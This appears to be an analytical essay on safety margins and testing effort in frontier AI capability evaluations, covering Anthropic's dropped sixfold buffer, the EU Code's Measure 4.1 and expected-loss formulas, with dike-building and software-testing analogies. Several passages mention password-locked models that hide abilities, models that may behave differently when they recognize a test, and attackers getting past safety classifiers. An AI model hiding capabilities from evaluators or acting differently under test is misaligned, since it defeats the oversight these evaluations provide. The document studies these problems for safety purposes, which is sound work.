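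Anthropic said that it chose the 50 percent mark to implement the buffer, but the policy contains no calculation linking the two. A 50 percent mark is more cautious than a 90 percent mark, but nothing shows that a model reaching it is a factor of six away from danger, rather than a factor of two or twenty.

The policy placed a model at level 3 if it already had the dangerous ability or could gain it through further work, such as fine-tuning and better tools, for less than 1 percent of its training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the limit was $1 million. Abilities that would cost more to bring out did not count, however dangerous they were.

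If a test triggered and the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic could switch them on and continue training. Otherwise, it had to pause and study the model. If the study showed that the test was too conservative, having triggered more than a factor of six before the next level, Anthropic would write new tests and amend the policy before resuming training. The amendment required its board's approval and consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. As with the American tenfold factor for children, Anthropic could shrink the margin only by producing evidence. If the study confirmed that the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards existed.

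Anthropic also planned for the possibility that a released model had been under-elicited and could pass the tests. The company would then stop supplying the model to new customers and look for serious risks in existing uses. It expected that, because of the buffer, it would usually not have to withdraw the model altogether.

### Why Anthropic dropped the number

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the policy and reviewed its first year under the old one. In the review, which is still on its page of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that tests in one domain "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". It could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might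 become necessary later.

The same review disclosed that some tests had lacked basic elicitation. They had not used best-of-N, in which testers keep the best of several attempts, or chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. Still, weak elicitation makes a test trigger later than it should, which uses up part of the buffer, and a company that cannot measure the buffer cannot tell how much is left.

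The new policy asked for informal estimates instead. Evaluators had to match the effort of a likely adversary, estimate how further scaling and research would change the results, and argue that the model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic kept the fourfold limit on effective compute but extended the maximum time between rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to test frequently at the expense of quality. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explains that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer a model needs, though it still described doing so as an aspiration.

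One can defend Anthropic's decision to drop its factor of six as honest, since a factor that nobody can measure invites the false security that Elishakoff warned about in engineering. But British engineers worked with a factor of 2 for decades before anyone could calculate what it achieved, and they learned from the structures they built. Anthropic gave up its number after one year, when no model had yet come close enough to level 3 to show whether six was too much or too little. A bigger buffer, or cruder tests that trigger earlier, would have been a more cautious response.

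### Safeguards for a threshold nobody could rule out

The next serious decision came in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which had no numerical buffer. Anthropic had not established that the model could give people with basic technical training significant help in making chemical or biological weapons. But it could not rule this out, as it had for earlier models, so it released Claude Opus 4 under the level 3 safeguards, which include classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content.

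The precautionary rule works as a margin without a fixed number. Suppose the threshold is 60, the measured score is 50, and the testers believe the model's true capability is 0 to 12 points higher than measured. It could be as high as 62, so the developer treats the model as dangerous. If two more months of testing narrow the range to 0 to 6 points, the highest plausible value is 56 and the model passes. The margin equals the testers' highest plausible estimate of the gap, so it shrinks as their evidence improves and grows as it weakens. A fixed margin of 15 points would treat the model as dangerous both before and after the extra testing. Unlike a fixed margin, the precautionary rule therefore gives developers a reason to test more thoroughly. However, Anthropic had to judge what was "plausible" without a written range like the one in this example.

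The consequences of a false alarm also matter. When Anthropic (2026) explained its third policy in February 2026, it reported that it had put the level 3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, but doubted that it could do the same at higher levels. According to a RAND report it cited, security strong enough to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was not currently possible. A company that can't rule out a threshold will find precaution easy if the safeguards are classifiers it has already built, but much harder if the safeguards don't exist and the only cautious option is to stop.

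By early 2026, doubt was normal when a model came near a threshold. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI R&D-4 threshold, roughly the ability to automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But Anthropic added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, as it had promised to do for every model clearly beyond Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

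Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. It described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds, with biology as the main example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes were not strong evidence that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial it had supported gave ambiguous results, and developers release stronger models before such studies finish. Precaution had protected the public in the meantime, but Anthropic found that its own uncertainty was a weak basis for asking other companies and governments to act.

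### What remains in version 3.4

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and contains no numerical safety margin. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model reaches one of the policy's capability thresholds make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely, but it leaves open which tests would show that a threshold has been passed. Anthropic commits to less than it recommends to the industry because it says it cannot follow the recommendations on its own. It promises to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead in building highly capable models. Outside a few such cases, crossing a threshold no longer obliges Anthropic to stop, which weakens any margin set before the threshold.

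Anthropic's definition of the threshold for automated AI research still includes some numbers. The company will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, provided that automated research is a plausible cause of much of the increase and further acceleration seems likely. Progress is measured as growth in effective compute. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, threefold from more compute and threefold from greater efficiency, then doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Anthropic reworded this definition in April and again in July, and critics have faulted the company for rewriting thresholds as it approached them.

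The word "expects" gives this threshold a kind of margin, because Anthropic can act on a forecast before it has the evidence. Anthropic also suggests it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder safeguards. This would be closer to the old buffer, since the first threshold would come some distance before the most important one.

No later version had appeared by mid-November 2026, when the newest entry on Anthropic's policy page was a risk report from August. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the company was considering a further update meant to preserve human control over the development of its models.

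### The European Code's margin

Anthropic could drop its buffer because the buffer was voluntary. In Europe, the AI Act places extra duties on companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must decide in advance what level of each serious risk it would accept, normally by defining measurable tiers of capability. It must then apply a safety margin when it judges whether a model is acceptable.

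The Code requires a margin that is appropriate to the risk and that takes account of three kinds of uncertainty:

- the assessment may be wrong, for example because of under-elicitation
- the model may gain capabilities after the assessment
- the safeguards may fail, for example because users find a way around them

It gives no size and no formula. A company could satisfy the wording with a factor of six or with a paragraph of reasoning.

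The first two kinds of uncertainty both concern hidden headroom, and a developer can combine them. Suppose a better-funded team could get as much out of the model as doubling its effective compute would, and new methods over the following year would add a further factor of three. The developer would then need a buffer of 2 × 3 = 6. A buffer of two, based only on today's under-elicitation, would leave the developer unprotected for most of the year. These figures are invented, but a developer could estimate real ones by testing old models with new methods.

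No capability margin m, however large, accounts for failing safeguards, because their failure doesn't change what the model can do. If a filter blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests in testing and attackers later learn to get 10 percent through, the exposure grows tenfold while the model's score stays the same. A company that follows Measure 4.1 therefore needs a margin on the strength of its safeguards as well as one on capability.

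Under Measure 4.1, the margin should also reflect the historical accuracy of similar assessments. This is the closest AI rules come to the way toxicologists check a default factor against data on many chemicals. A company whose earlier assessments greatly underestimated its models' capabilities would have grounds for a wider margin next time. But there is little record yet of how accurate past assessments were.

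### Margins with and without a number

METR's template for company safety frameworks separates quantitative margins from qualitative ones. A quantitative margin is a stated distance, such as Anthropic's factor of six, that anyone can compare with a result. A qualitative margin rests on reasons to think an assessment errs on the side of caution. For instance, the testers may have used easier tasks than the real danger involves, or given the model help that an attacker would lack. The margin in the Claude Opus 4 decision was qualitative.

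A quantitative margin needs a measurement stable enough to subtract from, and METR's measurements of the strongest models became unstable in 2026. A qualitative margin still works when the measurement is bad, but qualitative margins are hard to add up. If testers use tasks that are slightly too easy and a scaffold that is slightly too weak, the two biases point in opposite directions, and without numbers nobody knows which is larger.

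The margin a developer needs also depends on the safety argument it supports. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make. The developer might argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy although it could do harm. The paper holds that a claim of inability needs a large margin. This fits the problem of the lower bound, because a developer who relies on inability alone has no second barrier if a test misses the ability. A developer with good monitoring and filters can tolerate some error in its assessment of the model.

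That suggests a margin that varies with the safeguards already in place. A model with no special protections would have to score far below the threshold, while one with strong protections could score closer to it. Anthropic's 2023 policy was similar, since a triggered test halted training only if the safeguards for the next level were not ready.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use early warnings, but neither states how early the warning comes. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, which by the arithmetic above needs a buffer of more than a factor of two. Under the current *Preparedness Framework*, the margin is the gap between OpenAI's preset warning scores and the real threshold, and OpenAI sets the size of that gap for each test. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to "appropriate safety margins",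 which is close to the wording of the European Code.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* names critical capability levels and uses early-warning tests for each. In 2024 the company aimed to run these tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, with an adequate but unspecified buffer to cover the gap between tests. Anthropic's factor of six would not have been adequate on that schedule, because a model that narrowly passed one test could be at the danger level by the next. The 2025 revision describes an alert threshold, meant to signal that a model may reach a critical level before its next evaluation. In principle, this ties the size of the margin to the testing schedule, so a developer who tests less often has to set the alert lower.

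| Policy | Where the reserve lies | Stated size |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Between the point where tests trigger and the threshold | 6x effective compute |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | In the argument that a model is far enough from the threshold | None |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | In counting expected as well as observed acceleration | None |
| EU Code, Measure 4.1 | Between the assessed risk and the accepted risk | "Appropriate" |
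| OpenAI | Between warning scores and the threshold | "Appropriate" |
| Google DeepMind | Between the alert threshold and the critical level | None |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions have been more alike than their written policies. OpenAI paused over Astra, and Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because each company could not rule out a risk. No published figure determined either decision.

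### Margins in the model reports of 2026

Companies publish a report with each model release, and a numerical capability margin would appear there if they used one, but no 2026 report seems to include one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, mentions a margin without giving its size. Because the model was better at hacking than its predecessors, the company chose a "wider safety margin" for the classifiers that screen cybersecurity requests, and accepted that they would block some harmless ones. This margin covers failing safeguards, so it gives no protection if the testers have underestimated the model.

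Anthropic judged that the same model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the next threshold, replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Its November 2026 report on the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, gives more detail on how it makes such judgments. In one exercise, expert teams used the model on difficult biology problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

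The AI commentator thezvi agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the threshold had not been crossed, and asked what higher number would have crossed it. Without an answer, nobody can calculate the margin. A rise from 8.4 days to 15 is large, but 15 days is far from a threshold of 200 days and close to one of 20.

Anthropic's policy sets the threshold for automated AI research at an acceleration of AI progress by a factor of 2, and in the autumn of 2026 the company's measurements came very close to it. In August Anthropic reported that the acceleration was below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on a private version of the report, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging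 Indicators* (2026) notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

A factor of 1.97 is 1.5 percent below the threshold of 2, a gap far smaller than the measurement error. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's separate estimate from benchmark scores as 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The top of the interval is 1.47 times the estimate, so a company that wanted to keep the top of such an interval below 2 would have had to act once its estimate passed 2 / 1.47, or about 1.36. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the report on Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR published.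 With a margin of this size, Anthropic would have treated the numerical part of the threshold as met in September at the latest. The comparison is rough, because the estimates cover different sets of models and the threshold also depends on what caused the acceleration.

Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, in a filing with the US securities regulator. Zinner reports that it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. On 9 November, in its report on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The forward-looking clause worked as a margin should, because it led the company to act before a measurement forced it to. But Anthropic does not specify in the filing which future models it has in mind or how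 much acceleration it expects, so the size of this margin is also unknown.

Anthropic had by then also admitted in its filings that it had once failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterward. Such a delay uses up a margin faster when progress speeds up. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, a model would cross a sixfold buffer in almost ten months. At double the rate, it would take less than five. METR's review appeared on 5 November and concerned the models of 15 July. At the doubled rate, effective compute would have grown almost fourfold between those dates, nearly the maximum growth Anthropic allowed between tests in 2023.

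## Computing how much testing is worth its cost

Anthropic's sixfold buffer determined when the company tested a model, but neither that buffer nor the margins that replaced it specified how much effort testers should put in. Expected-loss optimization calculates that amount by weighing the cost of more testing against the expected loss from missing a capability.

The best argument for this method is that everyone who sets a testing budget already weighs the value of more testing against its cost. A developer who stops after two weeks has judged, knowingly or not, that a third week was not worth its cost. Writing that judgment down as numbers lets a colleague or regulator dispute each one. The calculation also gives more days to testing whether a model could help someone cause a pandemic than to testing whether it could help with petty fraud, because missing the first ability would do more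 harm. Finally, it gives testers a reason to stop. Shah and colleagues consider a rule without one, under which testers put in more effort than any likely attacker would, and judge it probably too conservative and a poor use of effort for improving safety.

### The simplest model

Suppose that an AI model either has a certain dangerous capability or lacks it. The calculation needs four numbers:

- p, the probability before testing that the model has the capability
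- L, the cost of treating the model as safe when it has the capability
- c, the cost of one day's work by an expert tester, including any delay it causes
- λ (lambda), the rate at which testers find a capability that is there

If λ is 0.02, the testers have about a 2 percent chance per expert-day of finding a capability they have so far missed. The chance that they still haven't found it after e expert-days is exp(−λe). At this rate, the chance of a miss falls to a half after 35 expert-days and to a tenth after 115.

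The total expected cost of e days of testing is

C(e) = ce + pL exp(−λe)

The term ce is the cost of the testing itself. The other term is the expected loss from a miss: the probability that the model has the capability, times the chance that the testers miss it, times the cost of missing it. Each extra day adds c to the total and takes away λpL exp(−λe). The total is lowest when the two are equal, so

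exp(−λe*) = c / (λpL), and therefore e* = ln(λpL/c) / λ

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 200 chance of having the capability (p = 0.005). Losses and testing costs are measured in expert-days, so c = 1, and a miss causes a loss of L = 100,000. With λ = 0.02, λpL/c = 0.02 × 0.005 × 100,000 = 10. The optimal effort is ln(10)/0.02 = 2.303/0.02, or about 115 expert-days.

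| Expert-days of testing | Chance of an undetected capability | Expected loss | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 500 | 500 |
| 50 | 0.18% | 184 | 234 |
| 100 | 0.07% | 68 | 168 |
| 115 | 0.05% | 50 | 165 |
| 200 | 0.01% | 9 | 209 |
| 300 | 0.001% | 1 | 301 |

The first day of testing costs 1 and lowers the expected loss by about 10. By day 115, another day would lower it by only 1, the same as its cost. Continuing to day 300 would cost another 185 and lower the expected loss by about 49.

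The total leaves out the safeguards the developer would have to add after finding the capability, which would happen in 0.45 percent of cases. If safeguards take 1,000 expert-days, including them adds about 5 expert-days to the total and reduces the optimal testing effort by about half a day.

At the optimum the remaining expected loss is always c/λ, here 50, whatever p and L are. If the capability were ten times as likely, the developer would test for 230 days and end with the same 0.05 percent chance of an undetected capability. If the loss from a miss were ten times as large, testing would also take 230 days, but the remaining chance would fall to 0.005 percent. Testing time grows with the logarithm of L, so each tenfold increase in L adds 115 days, and a hundredfold increase triples testing from 115 to 345 days.

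The cost c is easy to underestimate. Suppose an expert-day costs $2,000 in wages and L is $2 billion. Then L equals the cost of a million expert-days, and the optimal effort is 230 expert-days. But if ten experts work side by side and each day of delay costs the company $1 million in revenue, an expert-day costs $102,000, and the optimal effort drops to 34 expert-days.

### When the answer is zero

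The first day of testing lowers the expected loss by λpL. If λpL is no larger than c, the optimal effort is zero, because the first day is not worth its cost and each later day lowers the expected loss by less.

Suppose the capability in the example were ten times harder to find, with λ = 0.002. Then λpL/c = 1, its logarithm is 0, and the optimal amount of testing is zero. The model is still as likely to be dangerous as before, and the expected loss is still 500, but the test is too weak to be worth running. A developer who took this result to mean that the model was safe would release it with a one-in-200 chance of a dangerous capability and no evidence either way. It may be better to build a more sensitive test, which raises λ, or to spend the money on safeguards.

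*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026), a paper on searching large document collections, gives a check that does not need λ. Stopping is certainly right once even perfect information would not be worth the effort of getting it. In the example, a developer who releases the model untested loses 500 expert-days on average. A developer who knew for certain whether the model had the capability would use safeguards only when needed and lose 5 on average. Perfect information is therefore worth 495 expert-days, and no testing program that takes more than that is worth running, however good it is.

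### How high to build a dike

The same formula is 70 years old. On 1 February 1953 a storm broke the Dutch dikes in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. The government set up a commission to prevent a repeat, and its advisers included mathematicians in Amsterdam. Van Dantzig (1956) recounts in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* that, until a few decades earlier, engineers had built each dike to withstand the highest flood on record at that place. But records of high tides showed no practical upper limit, so a dike of any height had some chance of being too low. The question became how much safety was worth paying for.

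Van Dantzig assumed that a flood higher than the dike destroys everything behind it, with a value of V. Raising the dike by X meters costs k per meter, on top of a fixed cost. The yearly chance of a flood starts at p₀ and falls exponentially as the dike rises, at a rate α. To add up the losses of all future years, he asked what sum, invested at an interest rate of δ percent, would cover them. The best increase in height is

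X = (1/α) ln(100 p₀Vα / (δk))

This matches the testing formula term by term.

| Dike | AI testing |
|---|---|
| X, meters of added height | e, expert-days of elicitation |
| α, how fast the chance of a flood falls per meter | λ, how fast the chance of a miss falls per day |
| k, cost per meter | c, cost per day |
| 100p₀V/δ, expected loss at the present height | pL, expected loss without testing |

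Van Dantzig's most cautious values were a 0.38 percent yearly chance of a flood, an α of 2.6 (so that the chance halves with every 27 centimeters of added height), 10 billion guilders of property (V), a cost of 42 million guilders per meter of added height, and an interest rate of 2 percent after allowing for economic growth. With these values, the formula gives an increase of 1.83 meters, which would raise the existing 4.25-meter dike to about 6.1 meters. His fuller version, which assumed that the land sinks a meter a century and doubled V, gave 6.73 meters. He thought this combination of extreme values rather pessimistic and settled on roughly 6 meters as a reasonable estimate of a safe height.

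Van Dantzig doubled V, the estimated loss from a flood, to account for human lives, cultural treasures and the disorder that follows a flood, none of which he could price. He wrote that mathematics, statistics and economics could not determine this factor, and that the responsible authorities would have to choose it. In his formula, the doubling adds 27 centimeters to the height of the dike. So his optimization, like a fixed safety margin, contained a round number that somebody had to choose, although anyone could see what it stood for and how much height it added.

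Kind's *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* describes how the analysis directly produced a standard only for Central Holland, the richest and most populous area. Dikes there had to withstand a flood level expected once in 10,000 years. The commission set standards for the other coastal areas by comparing their potential damage with Central Holland's, without considering what their dikes would cost. For the upper rivers, a later committee chose a flood level expected once in 1,250 years. It considered only that standard and a weaker one, because earlier dike projects had damaged the river landscape.

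Van Dantzig's formula was still in use half a century later, when Eijgenraam's *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* called the solution "both incomplete and wrong". Van Dantzig had restored the same flood probability each time the dike was raised. But a growing economy has more to lose each time, so the acceptable probability should keep falling. The newer models Kind describes calculate how much to raise a dike, when to do it, and when to do it again. Between projects, the flood probability gradually increases as the sea rises and the land sinks. Because each project has high fixed costs, it is cheaper to raise the dike a lot at once and then wait.

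AI developers face a similar cycle, because better scaffolds and fine-tuning methods make each round of testing out of date. Recruiting experts and building a realistic test are fixed costs, which favors occasional thorough rounds over continuous light testing. Kind's proposed legal standard would also be useful here, because it marks when planning for the next dike project should start, about 20 years before the flood risk reaches the highest tolerable level.

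### A tenfold factor against a calculation

The Dutch also had to choose between a fixed factor and an optimization when setting flood standards. In 2008 a second Delta Committee recommended making every standard at least ten times stricter because population and wealth had grown since 1953, but it had not analyzed the costs and benefits. In *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*, Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues (2014) estimated that the dike improvements needed to meet this recommendation would cost 11.5 billion euros. Their calculation supported stricter standards in only three critical regions, which would receive two-thirds of the benefits of the proposed improvements. This approach saved about 7.8 billion euros. Their recommendation held when they repeated the analysis with many random combinations of inputs. In 2012 the responsible state secretary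 accepted the results as a basis for legislation.

Kind found that many coastal flood standards were already high for what they protected, while those along the Rhine and Meuse were too low. Multiplying every standard by ten would have kept that imbalance at greater expense. This is the strongest practical evidence for optimization over a uniform factor, though it comes from the people who did the optimizing.

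Dutch law combines the economic optimum with a minimum level of protection for everyone. According to the Dutch government's Delta Programme, the standards that took effect on 1 January 2017 limit each person's yearly risk of dying in a flood to one in 100,000, with more protection for areas where a flood would do the most harm. For about a third of dike segments, the economic calculation would allow a weaker dike than this minimum requires, so the minimum applies.

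### When to stop testing software

Testers have to learn how much is hidden while they search for it, whereas dike builders can measure the sea without waiting for a flood. Statisticians first solved the testers' problem for proofreading. According to NIST, the US standards agency, Starr worked out in 1974 when a proofreader who is paid by the hour should stop, if each missed error has a cost. The proofreader should stop when so few errors remain that finding the next one would cost more than it saves. Dalal and Mallows extended the rule to software in 1988, allowing for an unknown number of bugs.

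In the symbols used above, c is the cost of a day of testing and L is what the company saves by finding a bug before release instead of after. If testers have found k bugs by day t, and each bug has a constant chance of turning up per day, about k / (exp(λt) − 1) bugs are still hidden. Another day would find a fraction λ of them. Dalal and Mallows' rule is to stop as soon as that day's catch is worth no more than the day costs, which happens when

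k ≤ (c/L) × (exp(λt) − 1) / λ

On average, c/(λL) bugs then remain. The model of a single dangerous capability has the same remainder, which in that example is 1 / (0.02 × 100,000), or 0.05 percent.

*When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) applies the rule to a simulated program with 1,250 bugs, where finding a bug early saves a fifth of a testing day. The estimated rate λ is about 0.019. The rule stops testing on day 82, with 989 bugs found and an estimated 261 left, which matches the true number. If finding a bug early saved a whole testing day, the rule would stop at about 52 remaining bugs, around day 166. The example makes the rule look better than it would in practice, because the estimate of λ uses the complete test record, which nobody would have on day 82. The simulated bugs also fit the assumptions exactly, whereas in real programs fixing one bug often creates another.

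Dalal and Mallows answered almost every practical objection to Starr's rule by allowing for clusters of bugs and for bugs of different kinds and costs. But their full method was dauntingly complex, and NIST found it unclear whether the method would save much on real projects of limited length.

For AI, the more serious problem is estimating λ. Software testers can estimate it from the slowing rate at which they find bugs, but testers looking for one dangerous capability have nothing to count until they find it, and then the search is over. They could instead count something more frequent, such as elicitation methods that raise the score. Suppose they find ten such methods in the first 30 days and two in the next 30. The rate has fallen to a fifth in 30 days, so λ is about 0.054 per day, and the formula gives about half an improvement still to find. That estimate covers only the kinds of method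 the team knows how to look for. A new technique from another laboratory would raise the rate of discovery again.

### Formal models of dangerous-capability testing

The effort model treats λ as a fixed property of the test. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) give a reason to doubt this in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They rank dangers on a single scale and estimate a model's danger by the highest level that any test detects, which makes the estimate a lower bound. Each part of the scale has a sensitivity r, which measures how well the tests cover it. If r is constant, the probability that testers fail to detect that a model at level y has passed the threshold T is exp(−r(y − T)). With r = 0.2 per point, they miss a model ten points past the threshold 14 percent of the time, and a model two points past it 67 percent of the time.

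If r rises in proportion to effort, λ grows with the distance between the model and the threshold. A model that has only just become dangerous is then the easiest to miss, and developers encounter this case first because capabilities usually grow from below the threshold. Bova and colleagues do not include harms or testing costs, so their model cannot determine when to stop testing, but they designed it as a component for larger models that could. For a testing program built up over time, they recommend dividing investment between tests for the most severe dangers and tests close to the current estimated frontier.

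Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the losses to work out how convincing a clean result has to be. In red teaming, testers try to make a model behave harmfully, and a clean result means that they failed. Kaur multiplies the initial odds that the model is dangerous by the loss ratio L/K. The product is the factor by which the clean result must shrink those odds before release makes sense. For a regulator who starts at even odds and considers a dangerous release (L) a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay (K), the factor is 100.

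Kaur converts this into numbers of test prompts, assuming that an acceptable model gives harmful answers half as often as a dangerous one. If the dangerous model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100, the regulator needs 915 prompts with no harmful answers. That number rises to 9,204 if the rate is one in 1,000, and to more than 92,000 if it is one in 10,000. These rates are assumptions, and nobody knows them well for rare harms.

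A skilled team can learn much more from each attempt than from a prompt in a fixed set. If a campaign of expert testing succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. Matching that with a fixed set would take about 4,400 prompts when the dangerous model gives one harmful answer in 1,000. However, a hundred attempts by one expert, each building on the last, make up a single campaign, and a developer who counts them separately will greatly overstate the evidence.

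Kaur's rule and the effort formula can give different answers. In the worked example, the odds are 1 to 199 before any testing. With safeguards at 1,000 expert-days, the loss ratio is 100, so Kaur's rule would already permit release, but 115 days of testing would cut the total expected cost from 500 to 165. A developer who stops at the minimum evidence needed to justify a release can therefore skip testing that would lower the total expected cost.

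The method in use that is closest to this is narrower. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops repeating questions during an evaluation once the plausible range for the model's score is narrow enough, for example less than five percentage points wide. In nine trial settings, each with about 200 questions and ten planned attempts per question, it cut 57 to 97 percent of the attempts and changed the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

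The required precision does not depend on the consequences of a mistake unless the user adjusts it. The software also can't determine whether a better scaffold would raise the score, because it only repeats the test it has. For scores below 1 percent, where a rare success could be the first sign of a dangerous ability, it multiplies the width of the range by five before deciding whether to stop, so the test runs longer. This multiplier is a fixed safety factor in a procedure meant to avoid waste. None of the nine settings had a score low enough to trigger it, so Pilditch tested it separately.

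### Where λ could come from

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) measured returns to effort directly. A strong model, Opus 4.7, built scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, at four settings of reasoning effort. The weaker model's accuracy rose from 71.1 percent with scaffolds built at the lowest setting to 79.3, 80.7 and 85.6 percent at successively higher settings. The first step up produced the biggest gain, but the last step gained more than the one before it, so returns did not shrink as smoothly as they would under exp(−λe). Running more trial evaluations while building a scaffold did not predict a better result, so the number of test runs would have been the wrong measure of effort.

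These figures come from harmless tasks, and the settings of an AI scaffold builder do not convert into days of expert work. The figures also measure accuracy, whereas λ concerns the chance of missing a capability altogether.

Kaur's suggestion of a positive control comes closer. Testers work on a reference model known to have the capability, and the developer records how often they find it. If ten teams each spend 115 days on such models and nine succeed, the miss rate is 10 percent and λ is about 0.02, as in the worked example. One more or one fewer success would change the estimate substantially. Password-locked models, whose makers deliberately hid an ability, could serve as references. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build reference models but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them. The rate from the reference model will also be too high if the real model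 behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

### Where p and L could come from

The probability p must come from outside the test, since it describes what the developer believes beforehand. A developer could start with earlier models, looking at how far the last one fell short of the threshold and how much scores usually rise between generations, and then ask several experts for a probability. Van Dantzig also relied on ranges that competent people in the field took for granted when he studied dikes, and he pointed out that these were not confidence intervals in the strict sense. But he had a record of high tides going back to 1888, while AI developers have only a few years of models to draw on, and the tests keep changing.

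A quantitative risk model can build L from smaller pieces that experts find easier to estimate. Suppose ten groups a year attempt a certain attack. Access to the AI model raises each group's chance of success from 1 to 2 percent, and a successful attack does $20 billion of damage. The AI model then adds 10 × 0.01 × $20 billion, or $2 billion, to the expected damage each year. Critics who doubt the total can see whether they disagree about the number of groups, the help the AI model gives, or the damage.

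Governments already put values on damage and death. The analysis behind the Dutch flood standards, for example, counted 6.7 million euros for each life lost. Other quantities that go into L, such as the number of attackers and the help they get from a model, are much harder to estimate. Kaur describes the base rates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms as contested and largely unmeasured. Bova and colleagues built their model around capability thresholds partly because the data on real harm needed for a risk threshold are missing. Estimates of L therefore rest mainly on judgment and can have large errors.

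### Current practice

Two searches of research preprints found no developer or regulator that sets elicitation effort by weighing its cost against the expected loss. This is limited evidence, because a company could do the calculation internally and never publish it.

Most published rules that address testing effort refer to the attacker, as Anthropic's October 2024 policy did. Stelling and colleagues quote a company framework under which testers should extrapolate to the resources available to people who might misuse the model. They graded its justification at 75 percent and wanted the company to state what it assumes those resources are and how much computing power it uses for fine-tuning.

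The optimization should also account for the attacker's effort, as part of L, because a capability that testers miss does no harm if no attacker finds it. Suppose attackers find capabilities as fast as testers do but give up after 35 days. They would find a missed capability about half the time, which would halve L and reduce the optimal testing effort from 115 days to 80. If attackers could spend 300 days, they would almost certainly find it, so L would stay at 100,000 and the optimal effort at 115 days. Testing for 300 days to match them would raise the total expected cost from 165 to 301.

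## When a margin and an expected-loss rule give the same answer

When testing ends, the developer has a score m and must either release the model or treat it as dangerous. A fixed-margin rule adds a set amount to m and compares the total with a danger threshold, while an expected-loss rule compares the expected losses from the two possible errors. Any expected-loss rule of this kind can be rewritten as a margin, so choosing a margin implies a judgment about those losses.

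### From two costs to a margin

The model is over the threshold if its hidden headroom G is at least T − m, the distance from its score to the threshold. Let q be the probability of that. Releasing the model has an expected loss of qL, and treating it as dangerous has an expected loss of (1 − q)K. Release is the better choice when

qL < (1 − q)K, which means q < K / (K + L)

An example in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) assigns a loss of 20 to a false alarm and 80 to a miss. If the danger has a 30 percent chance of being real, the expected loss is 0.7 × 20 = 14 from acting on it and 0.3 × 80 = 24 from ignoring it, so acting is better. The two expected losses are equal when the chance is 20 percent.

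For a dangerous AI capability, L is much larger than K, so the cut-off is close to K/L. With a loss ratio of 100, the exact cut-off is 0.99 percent and the approximation is 1 percent. The approximation becomes exact if the developer counts the cost of safeguards even when the model turns out to need them.

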